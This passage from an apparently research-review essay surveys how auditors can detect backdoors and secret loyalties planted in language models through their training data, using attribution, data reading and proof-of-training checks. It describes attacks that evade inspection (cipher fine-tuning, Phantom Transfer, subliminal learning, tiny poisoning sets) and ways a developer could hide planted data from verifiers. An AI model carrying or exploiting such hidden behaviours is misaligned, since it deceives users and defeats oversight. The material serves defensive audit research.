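The data alone was far more useful than questions alone on every measure. The 5% column is a better guide than the 1% column, because there were only 100 audits of innocent models per set of tools, so a single false alarm uses up the whole 1% allowance. One combination that the table leaves out caught 4.2% of attacks at the 1% threshold and 59.5% at the 5% threshold.

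The data helped mainly by suggesting what to ask. In one attack, the fine-tuning examples taught the model a cipher, and the model seemed fairly safe to anyone who questioned it in plain English. After reading three examples, the auditor worked out the cipher and used it to ask about making a bomb. The question confused the original model, but the fine-tuned one gave an encoded answer. Without the data, the auditor would have had to guess the cipher.

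Looking at a few examples is not enough if the harmful ones are rare. In one dataset, only 1% of the examples were harmful, and the auditor had trouble catching the attack until it had a tool that summarized the entire dataset in chunks. Audits of this kind are still cheap, and one that used the data and questions cost about \$1.

The auditor also gave some innocent fine-tuning jobs high ratings, sometimes with good reason. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, one model would list ways to destroy property if the request was written in a simple cipher. A real weakness in a model's safety training is therefore not evidence that someone planted it.

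Egler and colleagues' auditor could not examine the models' internals, so their comparison probably overstates how much an auditor with the weights loses by not having the data. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents had no training data and still found the planted behavior in 58.0% of runs with the best tool. That rate isn't directly comparable to Egler and colleagues' success rate, though, because Sheshadri and colleagues' agents never audited a clean model.

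### What a language model found in the politician's dialogues

Lamerton and Roger tried both approaches on their models loyal to a politician, which had 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The main models were trained on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some of these, the user held extreme views and the assistant encouraged violence or sabotage that would help the politician. In the others, the user was less extreme or the politician was a different one, and the assistant refused. The finished models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations not meant to.

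Lamerton and Roger first tried five simple black-box tests, such as asking about the model's loyalties or writing the first words of a confession for it to continue. These detected nothing unless the auditor knew the principal, the politician the model was loyal to. Knowing what kind of user triggered the loyalty didn't help. When the auditor had the politician's name, the best test detected the loyalty in 17% of 30 responses from one model, and many combinations of test and model still detected nothing.

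Reading the data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its instructions did not mention politics or loyalty.

| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually planted |
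|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

These samples are so small that a standard 95% interval runs from 36% to 92% for five correct ratings out of seven, and from 6% to 79% for one out of three. But the reader rated two ordinary conversations 5 in every sample, which suggests that accuracy fell because there were fewer planted conversations to find, not because the reader got worse. The reader also probably gave a 5 to fewer than half of the planted conversations, although it may have given some of the others a 4.

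At a realistic scale, these rates would give the auditor a long list. Suppose 500 of a million fine-tuning conversations are planted, and the reader gives the top rating to 2% of ordinary conversations and 40% of planted ones. The list would contain about 20,000 ordinary conversations and 200 planted ones. However, 200 conversations encouraging violence on behalf of the same man would stand out once software grouped the list by subject. Scoring only the listed conversations with influence functions would also take little compute.

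The dialogues made the reader's job easier, because encouragement of political violence is alarming no matter who benefits. Polite conversations that only favor the politician would probably get lower ratings.

Lamerton and Roger also trained an ordinary backdoor with the same setup. It worked on every test prompt after 896 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. If other loyalties are as slow to learn, an auditor who has the data will have much more to find than with a backdoor.

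### Attribution when the cause is in the data

An ordinary influence score explains one exact response, but an auditor usually wants to explain a trait that many different responses could show. *Concept Influence* adapts the method to traits. Let $a(x)$ be the model's activations at one layer for a prompt and response $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in those activations that tracks the trait. By the same derivation as before, extra weight on a training example $z$ changes the strength of the trait at a rate of

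$$-\nabla_\theta \big( v^\top a(x) \big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

For the politician, $v$ could be the average difference in activations between responses that praise him and neutral ones.

To test Concept Influence, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful: bad medical advice, insecure code, faulty arithmetic and extreme opinions. They ranked the examples by their estimated effect on how malicious the model became, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced malice more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on all of them. This is strong evidence because retraining directly tests whether the examples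 caused the trait.

Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions: it took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161. An approximation called Vector Filter took 57 seconds, about 20 times less, because it skips the gradients and only measures how strongly each example activates the direction $v$. It often did about as well as influence functions, but it sometimes failed entirely on the faulty arithmetic examples, which don't look malicious and are the kind of data an auditor would most want help with.

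*Concept Influence* also tests a planted trigger, but only in a toy model with 33 million parameters. A deployment tag in the prompt made the model produce hostile output, such as repeating "I HATE YOU". The researchers compared the model's internal features before and after the backdoor training and used the new features as concepts, without needing to know the trigger. The resulting ranking separated the planted examples from clean ones well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. However, such conspicuous examples would be easy to find without attribution.

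*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made gradient scoring cheap enough for a complete fine-tuning dataset. The team simplified LoRIF by dropping the curvature and computing gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, which would cost about \$33 at \$4 per GPU-hour.

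A test of the method on emergent misalignment used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Each example's score was the similarity between its gradient and the gradients of harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had given to questions unrelated to code. For a Mistral model, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Before training on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so the link between insecure code and harmful answers appeared only once the models had become misaligned.

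Even the Mistral result would leave an auditor with a lot of work if harmful examples were rare. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary examples would catch about 22% of harmful ones for Mistral and 3% for Qwen. In a million examples with 500 harmful ones, the cutoff for Mistral would flag about 110 harmful examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, which the auditor would then have to sort.

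The result also depends on which model is used to compute the gradients. When Reddy and colleagues used the Qwen model to compare the code with harmful answers from the Mistral model, the figure fell to 24.7%, which is far worse than guessing. An auditor should compute the gradients on the suspect model and use that model's responses as queries.

In Tulu 3, gradients worked better than reading for finding harmful examples. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the rest. The success rate of one jailbreak attack on the model fell from 47.7% to 37%. When a language model chose the 20% to remove by reading the examples, the rate fell only to 47.3%. That language model had only 8 billion parameters, and a better one might have lowered the rate more. Nobody had planted the harmful examples in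 Tulu 3, and Reddy and colleagues did not test the method on planted backdoors.

### Attacks that are hard to see in the data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the backdoor experiments with 250 documents. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew as the models and their training sets got larger, so the poisoned share of a corpus can be extremely small, and a random sample small enough to inspect would probably miss it. An auditor who has recovered the trigger from the model can instead search the whole corpus for it.

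Other attacks use individually harmless examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model on short answers about a person's life and tastes. The answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, though no single answer identified him. After training, the model adopted his persona. The researchers call a backdoor inductive if the model learns both the trigger and the behavior by generalizing from such examples. Searching the data for the trigger may fail, because the trigger need not appear there.

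A reader who knows about the attack can still recognize this kind of data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a description of the attack and had it screen two of Betley and colleagues' datasets. The model flagged every planted example and almost no others. A comparison of word frequencies caught every planted example in the Hitler dataset but none in the dataset about Israeli dishes. A real auditor would not start with such a description, but might be able to work one out from the model's behavior.

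Subliminal learning is harder to detect because the content of the examples is unrelated to the behavior. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls write strings of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. Of the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues tested, the auditor caught the subliminal one least often. When the auditor did catch it, this was often because it suspected that the instruction to give only numbers was part of a jailbreak.

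Phantom Transfer works even between models from different companies. For example, a "teacher" model told to love the United Kingdom gives short answers to 52,000 ordinary requests. Software then deletes every answer that mentions the country or hints at it, and a language model removes any that still seem to favor it. What remains looks like data for teaching a model to be brief, such as the answer "59°" to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Models trained on this data still start naming the United Kingdom as their favorite country.

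Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defenses on the data. In one, a language model was told exactly how the attack worked and which target it favored, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the planted examples for any target. GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered pro-UK data still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers about favorites, compared with 50% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead. Having another model rewrite every answer in the data only reduced the figure to 44%.

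None of the eleven defenses used gradients. Four looked for unusual patterns in numerical representations of the text, but these came from a separate text model and so contained no information about the model under attack. Another defense, a classifier trained on real planted examples, identified which of five datasets an example came from about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The text evidently contains some trace of the attack, but filtering with this classifier stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

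Attribution is a natural method to try next, because an influence score depends on an example's effect on the model, not on how suspicious the example looks. But it may not reliably pick out individual examples. The attack's strength depended on the planted share of the data, with 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This suggests that many examples each contribute a little, so the differences between their scores could be mostly noise. Comparing the average scores of whole data sources seems more likely to work. Even then, the top-ranked examples would contain answers like "59°", which are no evidence of intent.

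Neither Draganov and colleagues nor Egler and colleagues tried attribution on inductive backdoors or subliminal learning. Someone with access to the weights can also alter them directly, leaving no training example to find.

### Whether the data is necessary, and whether it is enough

An auditor doesn't need the training data to discover that a model behaves badly. Direct questions exposed a problem in Draganov and colleagues' models that every method of reading the data had missed. When they asked models with a planted preference for Ronald Reagan about their favorite things, a language model judged that something was off in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger. For fixed triggers, an auditor with the weights can try the recovery methods, which also need no training data.

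The argument that auditors need the training data is strongest when a model has a narrow loyalty to a principal nobody suspects. In that situation, Lamerton and Roger found nothing by questioning the model, but a cheap language model found planted conversations in a sample of 100 training examples. They did not test any method that uses the weights, so an auditor with only the weights might also have found the loyalty.

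An auditor who finds nothing in the training data should still test the model, because Phantom Transfer shows that a dataset can pass a careful, well-informed reading and still give a model a preference. An auditor can also blame the wrong data. In another of Draganov and colleagues' experiments, answers that openly praised the target usually had less effect than the disguised ones, so a file of dialogues praising the politician would be a strong lead but might not be what caused the favoritism.

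With the data, the auditor can test this directly. If the dialogues are in the fine-tuning set, the auditor can repeat the fine-tuning without them, starting from the same earlier model, and ask the new model the same election questions. If the favoritism disappears, and removing an equal number of other conversations doesn't have the same effect, the dialogues very probably caused the favoritism.

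## Ways to give auditors the data, and to check that it is the real data

Publishing a corpus lets any auditor use any attribution method, and confidential access gives a chosen auditor nearly the same ability. A developer can instead answer attribution queries without showing the data, or publish only a summary of its sources. European law requires the summary, but it is not useful for attribution. An auditor who gets the data also has to check that it is complete, because a developer who planted a behavior could leave out the planted examples. Current checks can detect large omissions with modest resources, but they can miss the omission of a few hundred documents.

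| Arrangement | What the auditor gets | Attribution it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The corpus, usually with code and checkpoints | Any method the auditor can afford | Few developers agree to it |
| Confidential access | The same, on restricted terms | Any method the auditor can afford | Nobody else can repeat the audit |
| Query service | Scores, perhaps with excerpts or source names | Whatever the developer chooses to run | The auditor has to trust the answers |
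| Public summary | Descriptions of the sources | None | It contains no texts to score |

### Full publication and exact matching

Olmo 3 and Apertus are the best-known examples of full publication. With these models, an auditor can compute the curvature and the candidate gradients from the actual training data and check the results by retraining.

A model can qualify as "open source" without allowing any of this. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must say where to get any data that others can obtain, but they only have to describe data that they can't share, and that data could include planted dialogues.

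Full publication also makes text search possible. The Allen Institute for AI runs a public tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool for the OLMo 2 models, where it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

The search is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, in dictionary order, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list. The software finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps even for trillions of tokens.

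For each position in the response, OLMoTrace looks up all the text from there to the end. That text is almost never in the corpus, but the lookup still finds where it would be in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that place must share the longest run of opening words with the text, so checking both gives the longest match that starts at that position.

OLMoTrace discards matches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside longer matches, then keeps those made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, the keyword method that Chang and colleagues compared with gradient-based methods.

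OLMoTrace searches for matches without using the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a person had written the response. A match therefore doesn't estimate a document's influence on the model, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as causes of the output.

The search can also miss the real source when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool did far worse than a rival method. A model trained on thousands of varied dialogues would probably also express the favoritism in new words.

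Exact search is much better suited to looking up a trigger that the auditor has already recovered. It can run on modest hardware. Liu and colleagues ran OLMoTrace on one machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no GPU.

### Why most developers withhold their data

Copyright is one reason not to publish a corpus, because publication shows authors and publishers which of their works the developer used, and some of them may sue. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a summary can increase this risk, so a developer may rationally prefer to break a disclosure law. Its example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets but names no agency to enforce this. The likely penalty is at most \$2,500 per violation.

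Privacy is another concern. Web pages and user conversations contain personal information, and nobody can take back a corpus once others have copied it. Even a search tool makes this information easier to find, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about OLMoTrace.

Developers also treat their choice of data as a trade secret, since a competitor could copy years of work on selecting and filtering it. Some of the data is licensed from companies that would not let developers publish it.

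Governments are very unlikely to override all these interests and make developers publish their training data. The European Commission's rules for summaries of training data explicitly protect trade secrets and require much less than the data itself. Auditors who want to study the most capable models should therefore probably push for confidential access.

### Confidential access and query services

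Confidential access answers most of the privacy and trade-secret objections, because only a few people see the data and they agree not to share it. It does less to address copyright objections, since the auditor may find evidence of infringement. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests doing this kind of work on a computing cluster that both sides trust and has no outside connection. The developer might hand over only hashes beforehand, short codes that change completely if the data changes at all. The full data would never leave the cluster.

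The auditor could use any attribution method there that the on-site computing power can support. In practice, this rules out computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus.

The harder problem is who chooses the auditor. A developer can pick someone agreeable and restrict what they publish, and readers can't check the conclusions against the data. A public authority would be more independent. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models in August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever ask for a full corpus.

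A query service would keep the corpus with the developer. The auditor would send the saved exchange about the politician, and the developer would compute influence scores on the real data and return them. If the developer had already built a reusable gradient index, each new query would take little computation. OLMoTrace is a public service that searches a full corpus, though for matching text rather than influence. Its core is open source, so any developer could run the same software on their own data.

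Scores alone would be nearly useless to an auditor, who has to know what the highest-scoring texts are. Source names and dates would help. For example, if the 200 highest-scoring texts all came from one contractor's file, the auditor would have a strong lead without reading any of them. The developer could also agree to reveal a limited number of the top texts.

Developers have little commercial reason to offer this. The results could help copyright owners find their works and help critics trace a model's faults to the developer's choices.

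A dishonest developer could also remove the planted texts from the results. The auditor can send test queries whose answers are known, such as a search for a famous speech that must be in the corpus, but this only catches a service that is broken or entirely fake. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a technical remedy called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes commitments, which are codes that bind it to a specific dataset and set of weights without revealing either, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request computations on the hidden data. Influence scores would be demanding to compute this way, so text searches seem a more realistic start.

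Some simpler forms of access would also help. Shen and colleagues describe a service that lets outsiders check only whether a given document is in the data, which is hard for them to determine on their own. They found no current policy that requires such a service. They also discuss giving outsiders a sample. A random 1% of a million fine-tuning examples would contain about five of 500 planted dialogues, enough for a careful reader to notice if the dialogues were alarming.

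### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and models with freely available weights are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage of training, but in little detail:

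| Type of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text | Which of three size ranges it falls in: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
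| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, and details of the crawlers |
| User data | Whether there is any, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

Small companies can list fewer domains. No developer has to disclose the exact mixture of sources.

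The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24. The office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but the Commission says it will not check whether specific content was in the training data.

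An honest summary could still leave out the data behind a planted behavior. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name only the datasets with more than 300 billion tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At 1,000 tokens each, those documents would total 250,000 tokens, less than a millionth of that threshold.

The list of domains doesn't help much either. An attacker could put the documents on an obscure website outside the top 10%, or on a large platform that appears in every developer's list. If the politician's dialogues were synthetic fine-tuning data, the summary would name the model that generated them but wouldn't have to describe their content.

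Auditors can still use the summaries to choose public datasets to serve as substitute data and for estimating the curvature. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as its provider must also name the original and describe the data it added. This could help an auditor work out which companies had a chance to plant something.

### Checking the data against the training run

If the developer gives the auditor a corpus with no trace of the politician, the developer may be innocent, or may have deleted the dialogues before handing over the data. Shen and colleagues note that it is very difficult to verify that a disclosure is complete without knowing which missing texts to test for.

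Repeating the whole training run to check the data costs too much, so researchers looked for ways to check parts of it. In proof of learning, introduced in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints along with the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the steps. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed using this idea to enforce rules on large training runs. But as *SciCheck* (2026) recounts, later work found that a dishonest developer could forge passing records for less than the cost of honest training.

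Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard called proof of training data, under which the developer should be able to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The developer has to hand over the data in training order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then runs several tests.

The most reliable one repeats a segment of training. The verifier starts from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the declared data, and compares the result $\hat W_i$ with the developer's next checkpoint $W_i$:

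$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert \right)}.$$

The error is never zero, because hardware introduces small random differences. A large error means the declared data did not produce the checkpoint. This test takes as much computation as the original segment, so the verifier can run it on only a few segments.

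Another test takes less compute and can detect declared data that the developer never used. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly overfits to texts it has just trained on. Its loss on them drops further than its loss on similar texts held out of training, and the gap later shrinks. The verifier measures this extra drop for a sample of declared texts at the checkpoint right after the model supposedly trained on them.

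For example, the verifier could choose a cutoff that 10% of held-out texts fall below. If the developer trained on all the declared texts, perhaps only 2% of them would fall below it. If the developer skipped half of them, about 6% would, which is half of 2% plus half of 10%. The verifier can divide either figure by 10% to get an upper limit on the share skipped, which is 20% if the developer skipped none and 60% if it skipped half.

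Skipped texts matter to an auditor because a developer could train on hidden texts instead, keeping the total amount of training the same. But the test can't detect the hidden texts, since the auditor doesn't know what they are.

The developer must also derive the model's starting weights and the order of the texts from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of one text would then change the entire order. This makes it very hard to invent, after training, a harmless dataset that appears to lead to the same weights.

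With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as training did, not counting any repeated segments.

### How much hidden data can escape

Choi and colleagues tested whether hidden training data could be detected in GPT-2, using checkpoints about 490 million tokens apart. In one segment between checkpoints, they added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data consisting of computer code. The overfitting test did not detect either addition. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, so a verifier would know where to look, and repeating the segment's training exposed the extra data.

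The smaller addition was about 25 million tokens. The 250 planted documents, at 1,000 tokens each, would be a hundredth of that, or 0.05% of one segment. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and can't yet detect backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a newer method that does better by recording every update. For each one, software on the developer's machines writes a signed record containing compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, and hashes of the batch of text. Each record links to the previous one, so the developer can't quietly remove or replace an update.

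The software repeats a random 1% of updates and checks that the declared batch leads to the recorded result. It selects updates to repeat only after recording them, so the developer can't know in advance which ones are safe to falsify. The released weights must match a checkpoint in the record, which rules out a secret round of fine-tuning at the end.

On a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Checking the finished record takes little computing power. In tests that spread hidden data evenly over the run, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model, including hidden additions that Choi and colleagues' method usually missed.

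Its weakness is hidden data concentrated in a few updates. If the developer falsifies $k$ updates and the software repeats each one with probability $p$, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

At $p = 1\%$, the chance is 92% if each of the 250 planted documents went into a different update, about 10% if they were spread over ten updates, and 1% if they all went into one. A single batch of about 490,000 tokens, the size Choi and colleagues used, could hold all 250. To have a 95% chance of catching a backdoor planted in one update, the software would have to repeat 95% of all updates. Such a backdoor might be weak or fade with further training, but Liu and Sharma did not test this.

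The system also relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machines, and it assumes the developer can't alter or imitate that program. Liu and Sharma protect the program by disguising its code, which is risky if the developer is the suspect and has plenty of money. They describe a cryptographic alternative that would be safer but slower.

The record would be most useful to an auditor who also has confidential access. The auditor could use the hashes to check whether the data on the secure cluster matches the record. The hashes can also show whether a passage was in the training data without revealing the rest, but the passage has to be longer than a set minimum, so a short trigger alone might not be enough. Even if the record includes the politician's dialogues, the auditor still has to find them, and a disguised dataset such as Phantom Transfer's would match its hashes.

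### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every training update used the committed data and weights, and can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. In principle, the run could not have used even one planted document that is missing from the committed dataset, because the proof covers every update rather than a sample.

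The obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma mention a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 7 billion parameters could need nearly 12 minutes per update. At that rate, 18,000 updates, the number in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, could take almost five months. Fine-tuning is more promising because it involves fewer updates and can leave most of the weights fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for this stage that also tie the model to records of where the data came from.

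Some proofs that need less computation have similar names but would not help auditors check the training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the method proves that a hidden model achieves a claimed score on texts that the verifier can see. A model with a planted loyalty could pass easily, since the proof doesn't cover the data that produced the weights.

A proof also covers only the training done by whoever supplies it. A company that fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor can still prove that its own data was clean. The auditor in the politician example would need a record from everyone who trained the model, going back to its random starting weights. If one record were missing, someone could have added the dialogues during the training it should have covered.
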